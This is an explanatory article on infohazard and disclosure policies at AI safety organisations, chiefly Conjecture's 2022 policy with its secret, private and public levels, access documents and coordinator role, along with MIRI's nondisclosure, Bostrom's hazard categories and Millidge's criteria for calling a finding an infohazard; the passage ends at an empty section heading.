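# Infohazard and disclosure policies at AI safety startups and nonprofits

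## What is an infohazard policy, and why did AI safety organisations write them?

An infohazard policy is a set of written rules for findings that could do harm if they spread. It sets out which findings an organisation holds back, who may know about them, and what must happen before anyone releases them. A few AI safety organisations have adopted such rules since 2018 because they worried that their own research might help other people build more powerful AI before anybody knew how to make it safe. The fullest public example is Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which the London startup published on 29 July 2022, when it was about four months old. An earlier example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal.

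Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems much more capable than today's. Capabilities research extends what AI systems can do, for instance by finding ways to train a neural network faster or on less data. Conjecture argued for secrecy because it worried that capabilities research would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, before alignment researchers had solved their problem. The company thought AGI was not many years off, and it saw other companies racing to build it. If AGI arrives before alignment is solved, the outcome could be catastrophic, so on this view anything that brings AGI sooner does harm. Readers who think AGI is distant, or easy to control, will find much less to agree with in these policies.

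### Two meanings of one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The definition is broad, and Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a firm's trade secrets and the ending of a story.

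Several of Bostrom's categories fit AI research. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard lies in a general idea whose details a well-prepared person can work out alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard lies in drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has many options to search through, and a hint about which are promising saves that person work. In AI research, leaked training code would be a data hazard, a rough account of a new training method would be an idea hazard, and news that a serious laboratory has taken up an old method would be an attention hazard.

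By 2022 people were using "infohazard" for two different things, as Conjecture pointed out. Some meant information that directly harms whoever hears it, so the hearer would rather not have known it. Others meant information that makes a collective disaster more likely as it spreads or reaches the wrong people. Conjecture's policy covers only the second kind, and within it only information that brings AGI closer.

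The two kinds of harm call for different precautions. A warning is enough for a spoiler, because readers who have not finished the book can look away. But someone who learns a faster way to train networks may be glad to have it, and a warning would only advertise its value. The people who hold such information therefore have to withhold it, even from some who want it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wanted a separate word for information that does harm by spreading. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (Yudkowsky, 2022) asked readers to imagine a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. An average person might gain from knowing it, because they could sell the knowledge, but society as a whole would much rather that nobody knew. Yudkowsky objected that "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for information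 that hurts the person who hears it, and that these were now attaching to a mundane kind of secret. He first favoured "sociohazard", then "outfohazard", which another user had coined, and settled on "exfohazard" because his mind kept changing the word to that.

One reader of the post objected that biodefence specialists already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, and that it seemed fair to let them keep it. The same reader had once proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower, but admitted that this had not caught on either. "Exfohazard" caught on somewhat better, and Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation announced in April 2023, used it for its own policy on capabilities. Conjecture published its rules two weeks after Yudkowsky's post and thanked him for his feedback on them, but kept using "infohazard". In these policies the word means information whose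 spread could cause harm, mainly by speeding up the development of powerful AI.

### How safety research turns up faster training

Even a safety organisation that never tries to improve capabilities can produce a capability-relevant finding, which is a result, technique or idea that could help someone build more powerful AI. Suppose a researcher wants to know when a language model learns to flatter its users. The model is a neural network, which learns by working through a huge number of examples and adjusting its internal numbers slightly after each batch. The researcher saves copies of the network during training and traces changes in its behaviour back to the examples that caused them. This shows where the flattery comes from, and also that three in ten of the examples change almost nothing.

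The second observation hardly matters for the study of flattery, but a company that trains large models could use it immediately. If the company can identify the idle examples beforehand and leave them out, it can cut a 100-day training run to about 70 days, or train a bigger model on the same budget. This case is invented, and an organisation with a working infohazard policy would not publish its real ones. Cutting the sentence about idle examples from the paper may not be enough to hide the observation, because anyone who repeats the tracing method will see the same thing.

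Connor Leahy, one of Conjecture's founders, described a more direct route in a 2022 reply to a reader, written on Conjecture's behalf. He said serious work on aligning present-day kinds of models was "almost guaranteed" to turn up ideas that increase capabilities, because poor alignment is one of the main things holding those models back. For example, a model may have all the knowledge needed to summarise a contract but fail to stay on task. A technique that keeps it on task improves its alignment and also makes it more valuable to whoever sells it.

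This is harder for a policy to handle than the earlier examples, where the organisation could publish what it learned about flattery and try to withhold the rest. In Leahy's version, the useful safety result is also the capability gain, so the organisation can't publish one without the other. Leahy offered the claim as a judgement and cited no cases, so it doesn't show how often such findings occur or how valuable they are. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) had already expressed a similar view, describing alignment and capabilities work as closely related and giving this as one reason for keeping results internal by default.

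### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Leahy had come to the problem from open-source AI. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, as a loose online collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had built and kept under its own control. EleutherAI made its models freely available. GPT-J-6B was the largest open-source model of the GPT-3 type when it was released in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, more than three times the size, followed in February 2022.

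Conjecture formed the next month with three founders and five early employees, according to its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). Leahy and Black founded it with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company that made software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI. Conjecture planned to study large language models, partly by working out what goes on inside them, and to do so without advancing the frontier of AI capabilities.

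Unlike MIRI, Conjecture was a business. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Its backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried (Conjecture, 2022). The founders, who kept complete control of the company, argued that a business with products could bring in money quickly, choose investors who supported its mission, and offer researchers years of secure work. But a business with products to sell also has a commercial reason to keep a faster training method secret, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that motive from concern about safety.

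Conjecture's launch announcement of 8 April 2022 included an early version of the policy. The company planned to publish regularly on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field post their work. But results would stay internal by default unless someone decided to release them, and Conjecture would review every piece of work for infohazards before publishing it.

This looked like a reversal for people who had built their reputation on open models, and a reader asked Leahy whether he had changed his mind. He replied that EleutherAI had never had a rule of releasing everything. He wrote that it weighed each release and would not have put out a model that surpassed the state of the art, but that it had still run into "some difficulties" with infohazards. He thought its members had done remarkably well at not publicising every interesting discovery, but that a public community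 could contain information only so far. Leahy did not say what the discoveries were or whether any had leaked, so the evidence from EleutherAI is one founder's account of why openness and restraint were hard to combine, with no incident that others could examine.

Leahy drew a lesson about defaults from it. An organisation can later publish what it has withheld, but it cannot take back what it has published. He wanted each release to be a deliberate decision, made after time to think. He did not want to make publishing as hard as possible, and he expected that the decision would often be to publish. Conjecture would likewise release its models only case by case, while EleutherAI would remain a separate open-source group. Leahy added that Conjecture was writing a proper infohazard policy and planned to ask outside alignment researchers whether each piece of work should be published.

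### Why Conjecture made its rules public

Conjecture's policy appeared sixteen weeks after the launch. The company's earlier discussions of the subject had been informal, and the policy did not apply to them. It bound all employees and required every project to be labelled secret, private or public.

In September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published a post titled *Needed: AI infohazard policy* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. Nearly two years later, Conjecture noted that although people on the forum had written a great deal about infohazards, very few had tried to turn the discussion into rules an organisation could follow.

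Conjecture gave three aims for publishing its infohazard policy, one of which was accountability. It argued that organisations which train and experiment on large models must be extremely careful about advancing capabilities, and that a public policy signals commitment to this. "Shame on us if we break this principle", it wrote. Outsiders can hold the company to the published text, but they have little means of checking whether it complies, since they can't see what it successfully keeps secret.

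Another aim was to make collaboration between organisations easier. When researchers from two groups meet, each has to guess what the other will do with an unfinished idea, and they have to renegotiate trust every time. If both groups use the same labels, they can specify who else may hear an idea and then talk freely. Conjecture acknowledged that such an arrangement then rested mostly on people knowing that leaking an agreed secret would permanently ruin their reputation, but it thought this was enough in such a small field. The scheme also needs other organisations to take part, and eight months after Conjecture was founded, it knew of no other organisation that had publicly committed to a similar policy.

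Conjecture also hoped to start a conversation that would lead to better policies than its own. It had shown the draft to many people in the field, including Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Kosoy and Yudkowsky. The reviewers disagreed about some of the content and presentation, but the company published it anyway, called it imperfect and asked for criticism. In the November retrospective, the only reasons it mentioned were accountability and the wish that others would publish or adopt something similar.

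### The main documents by date

- 22 November 2018: MIRI announces that most of its results will stay internal unless it decides to release them.
- 21 September 2020: Kosoy posts *Needed: AI infohazard policy*.
- 8 April 2022: Conjecture launches and promises nondisclosure by default.
- 15 July 2022: Yudkowsky proposes a separate word for information that harms through its spread.
- 27 July 2022: Wentworth posts *Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research*, which LessWrong files under the same heading.
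- 29 July 2022: Conjecture publishes its policy. A later version on the company's own website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), still bears the date July 2022 but leaves out the preface with the three aims.
- 23 November 2022: Conjecture reviews its first eight months, the policy included.
- 19 April 2023: Orthogonal names Conjecture's policy as a sensible precedent for its own internal sharing.
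- March 2026: Leahy announces in a retrospective that Conjecture is drawing to a close, and moves to the nonprofit ControlAI.

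## Which findings does Conjecture's policy cover, and how does it classify them?

Conjecture's policy covers only "direct infohazards related to AGI Capabilities". It applies to employees, interns and outside collaborators, and it is not retroactive. It excludes information that would only embarrass the company or hurt its reputation, which managers could otherwise hide in the name of safety. Conjecture wrote that it should explicitly extend the policy's scope if it ever wanted to hide other kinds of information.

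Suppose the researchers who traced a model's flattery back to its training examples are on an interpretability team at Conjecture, studying what goes on inside a network. They now know that leaving out the idle examples would shorten training by about 30%. This kind of by-product is plausible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which sets out the field's unsolved questions, says that understanding how models work could lead to better training procedures, among other things.

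### Five presumptive infohazards

Conjecture gave five examples of "presumptive infohazards". It did not define the adjective, but the natural reading is that staff should treat these things as infohazards unless someone with authority decides otherwise. The examples are leaks of:

1. code that trains networks faster;
2. a new technique for training them faster;
3. a new, specific theory that leads to such techniques;
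4. the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for faster training;
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

The flattery team could easily leak any of the first three. Its script for dropping idle examples is code, and its method for spotting them beforehand is a technique. An account of why some examples go idle might be a theory that others could use to develop their own techniques.

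Items 4 and 5 are less obvious, because anyone can already read about the technique. Conjecture included them because, in its view, they draw attention to ideas that do harm on average, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Suppose an obscure paper had described the idle-example trick three years earlier. A company that wants to train faster has thousands of such papers to choose from, and most of the tricks in them won't help much. If the company hears that Conjecture trains its own models this way, it learns that a capable team tried the trick and kept it, which it could not have learned from the paper. News that Conjecture is only interested in the trick is weaker evidence, but it still shortens the list of papers worth trying.

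How much a disclosure shortens the list depends on who makes it, as one alignment researcher argued in a later forum discussion of when to call something an infohazard. People propose routes to powerful AI all the time, and a stranger who happens to name the right one will probably be ignored. A prominent scientist giving a keynote lecture, or someone who publishes ready-to-run code, is more likely to get attention. Conjecture was only months old, but its staff's record with open language models gave other developers some reason to care what it used.

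Staff also have to follow items 4 and 5 consistently, or they will defeat the purpose. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because a rival who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. If a researcher talks freely about nine published training methods but avoids discussing a tenth, the listener can tell which one to look at. To avoid this, staff would have to be equally vague about methods that don't interest Conjecture.

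All five examples concern the speed of training, although the stated scope is AGI capabilities in general. A technique that keeps a model on task, making it more useful without speeding up training, seems to fall within the scope but matches nothing on the list. The word "direct" doesn't settle whether the policy covers it, because Conjecture left the term undefined and items 4 and 5 do their harm indirectly, by changing what other people pay attention to.

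### Three levels, and what they attach to

Every project at Conjecture has one of three disclosure levels. Secret information may go only to individuals named on a written list, which can include people outside the company. Private information may go to named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture, or everyone at Conjecture and Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. Public information may go to anyone. Conjecture counted anything on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the public channels of EleutherAI's chat server as public.

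If the idle-example trick is secret, perhaps five people know it: the two researchers who found it, their project lead, an engineer who will test it, and Leahy. Leahy is on every list because, as infohazard coordinator, he has access to all secret and private projects. If the trick is private to Conjecture, any colleague may hear about it and use it in their own work, but nobody may post it on a forum or put it in a paper. If it is public, staff may discuss it with anyone, though the company still asked for discretion, since talking about something at a conference is different from emailing everyone about it.

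Staff can attach these labels to repositories (shared stores of code and its change history), projects or ideas. Conjecture wanted to label repositories and projects where possible and single ideas only as an exception, because ideas are very hard to keep track of. Administrators can't restrict access to an idea mentioned in conversation the way they can with a folder.

Conjecture also preferred large containers because a hundred secrets are harder to keep than one. If the flattery project had produced twenty insights, four of which could speed up training, and each insight had its own label, a researcher would have to remember before every conversation which four are sensitive and who knows each of them. With one label on the whole repository, the researcher only has to check whether the topic belongs to that project. But the single label also restricts the sixteen harmless insights. Conjecture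 accepted this drawback and called the method crude. The loss is real by the company's own account, since the same document describes 99% of ideas as "brain food" whose whole value lies in being shared.

A team can limit how much it keeps secret by splitting a project. One of the example scenarios that Conjecture kept alongside the policy concerns an employee on a public project who thinks of experiments that might improve capabilities. Conjecture suggests that the employee talk privately with the project lead or the coordinator, assume for now that the risk is real, and perhaps start a separate secret project to investigate. The flattery study could then stay public while the work on idle examples was restricted to a list of named people. This works only if the two can be separated. The tracing method itself exposes the idle examples, so the team might have to keep the method secret too,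 which would leave the public study with little to report.

Conjecture advised staff to use the private level sparingly and to make things either secret or public. It called fuzzy groups "a necessary evil" because it could not keep a formal record of every exchange of ideas. After a leak, a list of five names would be much more useful than the name of a group, because a group's membership changes. If the access document (the file that records who knows about a project) lists "Redwood Research", it doesn't show which of Redwood's staff have heard about idle examples, or whether someone who joined last week may hear about them.

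The private level is still useful as a temporary classification. In its advice to staff, Conjecture described potential infohazards as "private by default" and urged people to formalise them as secret as quickly as possible. A new idea from one of the flattery researchers would therefore be private until somebody drew up the list needed to make it secret.

### How a new project gets its level

When a project starts, the project lead and the coordinator decide together whether it is infohazardous. Their conversation has to cover four questions:

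1. What information does the project cover?
2. In what forms does that information already exist?
3. Who knows about it, and who should?
4. What level do they propose?

For the idle-example project, the answer to the first question might be the method of spotting idle examples and the measurements of time saved. The answer to the second is a page of notes, some code in the flattery repository and a thread in the company's chat. For the third, two researchers and their lead know about the finding, but eleven people can read the thread. The engineer who will run the larger test needs to know about the finding, but most of the eleven do not. The lead and Leahy classify the finding as secret, write an access document, and move the notes and code into a folder that only people on the list can open.

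Under the policy, it is easier to make a project secret than to end its secrecy later. Anyone may ask the coordinator, Leahy, to start a project as secret, and he accepts by default. To refuse, he must show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately, which in effect lets him delay the request rather than veto it. Ending a project's secrecy requires the agreement of many more people.

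Conjecture also wrote that any new project which "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should begin as secret. Taken literally, this covers most of what the company did, since interpretability research could conceivably improve training even before anyone notices an idle example. The flattery study would have had to start as secret, even though it was then only a question about flattery.

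Another example scenario softens the rule. An employee thinks an experiment has a very small but positive chance of improving capabilities, and asks whether any chance is small enough to ignore. Conjecture suggests that "a policy should be practical", so staff may discuss the idea without treating it as secret if the chance is low and the idea would help alignment, but should return to the more cautious procedure if in doubt. This reading is workable, and much looser than the rule's "conceivably". But Conjecture stated that the scenarios were not policy, so an employee who followed this one would be relying on advice that conflicts with the rule's wording.

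In the July 2022 post, Conjecture promised to revisit this clause after a trial of some months and write better guidelines for choosing a level. The later version on its website keeps the strict default but drops the promise and the scenarios, and it contains no such guidelines. Conjecture may have written guidelines for internal use.

### Leventov's objection

Roman Leventov, a reader looking for a policy to learn from, thought Conjecture's was "more of a process document". He wanted guidance to help a researcher decide whether to treat an idea as infohazardous, and why. He found that, apart from the five examples, the document left this to the judgement of project leads and the coordinator. He acknowledged that Conjecture might have written criteria and be keeping them private or secret.

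The objection is largely right. The policy clearly covers the idle-example trick, since a new technique for faster training is item 2 on the list. It is unclear whether the policy covers the tracing method, a safety tool that happens to expose idle examples. The list also includes a training trick whether it saves one day in a hundred or ninety. None of the four questions is about how large the gain is or what alignment research would lose by keeping the trick secret.

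Conjecture could argue that criteria would give a false sense of precision. It wrote that some infohazards are not that bad to leak while others are very bad, and that people usually can't tell beforehand which kind they have. If so, a cautious default and a person to consult may be the best an organisation can do when a project starts. The argument is weaker six months later, when the team has run experiments and knows much more.

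*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules under which researchers normally release their data and code but may withhold material as infohazards. To get full marks for transparency, they must list what they withhold, justify withholding it, describe how others can get access and what they have done to limit the damage from withholding it, and state a condition for reconsidering the decision. Conjecture's access document records who knows about a project and what they may say more widely, but the policy does not require it to record why the project is secret or what would change that decision.

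### Millidge's four conditions

Beren Millidge, who was head of research at Conjecture before co-founding the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI company Zyphra, proposed much stricter criteria in 2023, as part of a wider case against strong secrecy norms. He argued that people should call something infohazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence that it meets all of these conditions:

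1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. The machine-learning community does not already know about it.
4. It is purely a capabilities finding, with no implications for safety.

The two rules give different answers to most versions of the flattery team's discovery.

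| What the team has | Conjecture's policy | Millidge's test |
|---|---|---|
| An untested hunch that some examples are idle | Secret by default | Not an infohazard: no evidence |
| A 30% saving on a small model | Secret by default | Not an infohazard: no evidence at scale |
| The same saving on a large model, new and separable from the flattery work | Secret by default | Infohazard |
| The same saving, inseparable from a method that explains flattery | Secret by default | Not an infohazard: it has a safety use |
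| A saving that another group has already published | Technique is public; Conjecture's use of it is a presumptive infohazard | Not an infohazard: already known |

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, as research on optimizers shows. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers, or parameters, during training. The standard one for language models is AdamW, and many papers have claimed that a replacement trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of four sizes, carefully tuning each one. Some of the claimed gains came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting a single AdamW setting in a widely used recipe could double its speed on a small model. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW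 on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

The idle-example trick is a different kind of speed-up, but a similar decline would change the decision. A 100-day run takes about 71 days at 1.4 times the speed and 91 days at 1.1 times. The team might have restricted access to a whole repository to protect a trick that saves nine days, and that might save nothing on models as large as a leading company's.

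Experts can also disagree about whether a gain survives at scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that three of the newer optimizers stay about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, given better rules for adjusting settings as models grow. A coordinator who applied Millidge's second condition after reading only Wen and colleagues might have released something that a later experiment showed to be valuable.

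Millidge's test also has a timing problem. Someone has to run the large experiment before a finding can be called an infohazard, and the four conditions include no rule for the weeks in between. If the team talks freely while it waits for results, the decision may come too late to matter. The test also requires a safety group to do capabilities research before it can justify keeping a finding secret. Millidge knew that many alignment researchers were unwilling or unable to do this, and thought this was a large part of the problem. He had often heard about a supposedly dangerous idea, then learned what it was and found that it had been in the literature for years with mixed results. A literature search, which the third condition requires, would have caught those cases without any experiment.

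The alignment researcher who raised the point about keynote lectures accepted that Millidge's test might have improved matters where he worked, but opposed it as a general rule. The main objection was about scale. If powerful AI will need ideas that nobody has yet put together, the early pieces won't improve today's systems, much as the first work on rocket fuel did nothing for aeroplanes. Such a piece would fail Millidge's second condition however dangerous it was. This matters most to people who expect AI to move to new methods, since those who expect the same methods on bigger computers would not see much hazard in a trick that fails on large models.

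The same researcher wanted to replace the fourth condition, under which any safety use clears a finding for release. Leahy's on-task technique would always meet that condition, however much it increased capabilities. The researcher proposed asking instead whether capabilities researchers would find and publish the idea anyway before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If they would, the team can keep quiet and work on something else until they do, even if this somewhat harms safety research. Every company that pays for training has a reason to look for wasted examples, so the flattery team could probably expect somebody else to publish the trick. Whether the team should wait would then depend on how badly other alignment researchers needed the tracing method in the meantime.

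## Who may see a secret, and who can release it?

Conjecture required an access document for every secret or private project. Once the project lead and Leahy have classified the idle-example trick as secret, only the people named in its access document may discuss it.

### What goes into an access document

The document for the idle-example trick would name the five people on the project, including Leahy as coordinator. If three other colleagues had read about the trick in the chat thread before anyone restricted it, the document would name them too, because it has to show who knows about the project as well as who works on it. When a private project becomes secret, people who know about it but will not work on it go on a separate list.

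The team keeps the document in a folder or repository that only project members can open. Conjecture called it "a minor infosecurity hazard", presumably because anyone who stole it would learn whom to approach, but thought staff could not coordinate without it. Project leads were to check quarterly that it was up to date.

Everything related to a secret project is secret unless the team has whitelisted it, which means agreeing in writing that more people may know it. If the engineer books a lot of computing time and colleagues ask why, the engineer may say only that it is for a secret project. Before adding that the project concerns training data, the engineer needs those who know the secret to agree and that detail to be written into the access document. Sharing even a harmless detail without this written agreement is a breach, and the same rule applies to Leahy.

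Whitelisted information becomes private, so the engineer could then share it with colleagues at Conjecture. Read literally, the whitelisting rule is stricter than the rule for making the whole project private. "Those who know the secret" would include the three colleagues who read the thread, so eight people would have to approve whitelisting one sentence, while only the five on the project would have to approve making the whole project private. Conjecture probably used the two phrases loosely and did not intend this difference.

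### Adding a person to a secret

Suppose the engineer wants help from a colleague who is good at statistics. Under Conjecture's rules:

1. Anyone already in the secret may propose a new person.
2. The proposer discusses it with the project lead.
3. The proposer then informs all current members and gives them a chance to object.
4. If a member objects, the coordinator decides.
5. If everyone agrees, the coordinator can still veto the addition, but is supposed to do so only because of private information that makes it a bad idea.

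So if one team member objects, Leahy decides whether to let the statistician in. If the whole team agrees, he can still veto, but only because of something he knows and they don't, so they can't easily check his reason. He might know, for example, that the statistician already works on another secret project and would learn too much by combining the two.

Conjecture accepted that this takes time. In one of its example scenarios, an employee at an informal gathering of alignment researchers hears someone describe an idea close to a secret project, and may never get another chance to talk to that person. Conjecture advised following the process anyway and not discussing the project, because the delay is "a feature and not a bug". The employee may still ask how far the other person has got. An employee who wanted to tell a romantic partner a secret, and thought it worth doing, was supposed to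 ask the team to add the partner to the secret, though Conjecture thought it much easier not to bring the subject up at home.

Private information is easier to share. If the trick were private to Conjecture and Redwood Research, a Conjecture employee who wanted to discuss it with someone at Redwood would first check whether anyone there already knew about it. The employee would then discuss the infohazard concerns with that person, explain which groups had access, and afterwards tell colleagues at Conjecture. Staff don't need permission, but they should ask first if in doubt.

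Conjecture did not explain what to do if the check shows that nobody at Redwood has heard about the trick. Only groups in the access document may receive private information. The policy has a five-step procedure for telling one more person about a secret, but no procedure for adding a group to that document.

### The coordinator and his successors

Besides deciding who could be told a secret, Leahy could see every secret and private project, determine whether information was related to one, and block a project's move from secret to private. He would also judge whether a leak was deliberate. But he could not whitelist a detail or release a project on his own. Most of his powers limited the spread of information, except that he could admit a new person over members' objections.

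If Leahy could no longer serve, the role would pass to Gabriel Alfour, then Sid Black, then Adam. The policy uses only first names, and "Adam" is most likely Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's incubator for new alignment researchers. The later version on Conjecture's website gives the order by job title, from the chief executive down to the research leads, in one passage but keeps the four first names in another. The two passages would conflict if one of the four changed jobs or left.

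Conjecture left succession planning out of the policy, which could cause trouble in an emergency. Alfour, the next person in line, has no access to the secrets beforehand. If Leahy suddenly became unreachable, Alfour would first have to find out which secret projects existed, and only a project's members can open the folder that holds its access document. The published rules mention no central register of projects, though Conjecture may have had one, since it withheld the details of how it stored information.

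When two organisations share a secret or private project, both organisations' coordinators have access. If two Redwood researchers joined the five people on the idle-example project, the list would grow to eight, assuming Redwood has a coordinator who would be added too. The two organisations should agree on at least one trusted person to adjudicate if they want to make the work public.

### Moving a project between levels

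Anyone may propose changing a project's level, but the conditions depend on the direction.

| Move | Who must agree | Conjecture's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator | Permitted |
| Private to public | Every project member and a strong majority of outside trusted sources | Permitted, but irreversible |
| Public to private | No procedure given | Avoid; if something must be hidden, make it secret |
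| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead | Only for particularly sensitive information |

The policy describes no direct route from secret to public, so the team would apparently have to agree twice, first to make the project private and then to make it public. The coordinator has an explicit vote on the first step but not on the second, unless he counts as a member of every project he can see. The policy also leaves unclear who the members of a private project are. If the idle-example trick were private to all of Conjecture, "members" might mean the five people working on it or every employee.

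Conjecture discouraged making a project more secret once it had begun because of the Streisand effect, the tendency of concealment to attract attention, which Bostrom had also warned about. Anyone who wanted more secrecy had to make the case to the project lead or the coordinator. At the start of a project, however, Leahy had to justify refusing a request for secrecy. A researcher with doubts could therefore act on them much more easily on the first day than six months later.

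To make a private project secret, someone has to tell everyone with access about the change, have them read the infohazard policy, and add them to the list, where feasible. This is impossible for a public post, because nobody knows who has read it.

### The outside reviewers

In the July 2022 post, Conjecture named four people it was considering as trusted sources:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI
- Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit
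- Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI
- John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher

None of the four had been confirmed. Conjecture wrote that it was still contacting people and would include them once they agreed, and it asked readers to suggest others. All four had commented on a draft of the policy, but that did not commit them to judging the company's findings. The version on Conjecture's website still requires outside approval but names nobody. Its passage on breaches refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above, which is no longer there.

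Conjecture did not specify how many reviewers a team had to consult, how large a "strong majority" was, or how reviewers would learn about a finding that was still private. Reviewers can't judge the idle-example trick without knowing what it is, so consulting four outsiders reveals it to four more people, even if they advise against release.

The outside check applies only when a private project becomes public. The lead and Leahy can label a new project public from the start without consulting anyone else. In April 2022 Leahy had planned to ask outside researchers about each piece of work, but under the July rules the reviewers would see only work that someone inside had already thought worth restricting. If the lead and Leahy overlooked the idle examples and labelled the flattery study public, no outsider would have a chance to notice the examples before publication.

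### What unanimity does to the odds

The more people know a secret, the harder it is to get everyone to agree to release it. If each person independently agrees with probability 0.9, the chance that all *n* people agree is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three people, 59% for five and 35% for ten. A harmless project with ten people on its list would therefore stay secret about two times in three.

Colleagues don't decide independently. They hear the same arguments, one of them may persuade a doubter, and the team can try again next month, so agreement is more likely than the calculation suggests. Requiring everyone to agree still makes release less likely, and a single person who stays unconvinced can hold it up indefinitely.

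A commenter on Conjecture's post called the problem a "minor bug". The commenter wanted the number of required approvals to grow more slowly than the group, partly so that large groups could act and partly because the existing rule gave small groups too much power.

If eight of the ten people had to agree, rather than all ten, the harmless project would be released 93% of the time, but more mistakes would also get through. Suppose the finding is dangerous, but so hard to assess that each person has an even chance of wrongly approving it. All ten would approve it about once in a thousand cases, and at least eight would approve it in about 5% of cases. A team of three would approve it unanimously in 12.5% of cases. Unanimity therefore protects least in small teams, and Conjecture's rules try to keep the team around a dangerous finding small. The outside reviewers partly compensate for this,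 but only when information moves from private to public.

The reviewers would probably block little harmless work, and their main drawback would be delay. If three of four had to approve a harmless project, and each independently did so with probability 0.9, they would approve it about 95% of the time.

### Complaints about speed

A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, worried that the rule for moving a project from secret to private looked like decision by consensus, which the commenter opposed in any organisation that has to move fast. The commenter wanted one person to own the decision or, failing that, a veto to require a set number of people. Either would stop one hesitant member from holding up the rest, though a single owner would remove the protection against that owner's mistakes.

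The commenter also worried about waiting for outsiders. Lightcone often assumed that every external party would be too slow, and that something that should take days would take months. The commenter suggested that reviewers agree in advance to vote and to reply within, say, a month.

The coordinator could also become a bottleneck, especially if he was busy with other projects. The commenter imagined a team finishing two months late because it could never get hold of him to ask whether it could bring in Alice, Bob or Charlie, each of whom would have sped up the work. To prevent this, the coordinator could commit to response times:

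- **Sharing a private project with someone:** an answer the same day, with a target of under three hours.
- **Adding a collaborator to a secret project:** an answer within two days.
- **Changing a project's level:** an opinion within five working days, and within two weeks of the request either a refusal or the start of a plan to make the change.

The commenter was unsure how many projects Leahy would coordinate and asked Conjecture not to take any of the points too strongly. Still, the risk was real, because Leahy, the chief executive, also had to approve every new name on every secret list. Deadlines for his own answers would have weakened secrecy little, since he could still refuse. The version on Conjecture's website has no deadlines, and it keeps the unanimity rules and the outside reviewers.

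### One person who sees everything

The Lightcone commenter also worried about Leahy himself. He would hold a lot of secret information that no colleague knew in full, so he would have nobody to think through the company's whole strategy with. The commenter found strategic decisions very difficult without such a person and suggested that two people should know all the secrets.

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) discussed how the same policy affected employees, as part of a much broader criticism of Conjecture. Its anonymous writers included a technical AI safety researcher and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They considered the policy a fairly standard way of siloing research, comparable to what hedge funds and classified projects do, but argued that it centralised power in the chief executive even more than is usual at a technology company. Staff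 might not know the details of much of Conjecture's work, or even that it existed, so they would be less able to judge the company's strategy or give useful feedback. They also might not know whether the company was adding to the risk from AI.

This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose three secret teams each find a way to cut training time by 30%, and the savings multiply. Each team knows it could shorten a 100-day run to 70 days. Only Leahy knows the three methods together would shorten it to about 34 days, so only he can ask whether a safety company should be building such a system. Ideally, Conjecture wanted people with no need to know not to learn even how many secret projects there were, so an employee on one team could not easily guess that the other two existed.

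The critics were unsure how serious the problem was in practice, because they didn't know how much Conjecture kept secret internally. They cited no decision that went wrong because of it. Conjecture rejected the post as a whole in its reply and did not address this point.

Conjecture had already given two reasons for having a coordinator. Staff needed a dedicated person to discuss infohazards with, who could set standards and settle unclear cases, and whoever was running the company needed "a map" of what it was working on and what it was deliberately avoiding. The second is a good reason to give the chief executive full access, because teams in separate silos may do the same work without realising it, and somebody has to be able to notice. Conjecture also wanted as few people as possible to know each secret, since each additional person makes a leak more likely.

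None of this requires the chief executive to be the only person with full access. A second person would add only one name to each list, and would give Leahy someone to consult and Conjecture a successor who already knew the projects. Alfour, the next in line, would have been the obvious choice, but he would have done less to address the critics' objection, because he was also a founder and the founders controlled the company. The outside reviewers could not address it either, since they would see only what a team wanted to publish. Conjecture would have needed someone who did not answer to the founders and could look at the projects that stayed secret.

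## How are secrets kept, and what happens after a leak?

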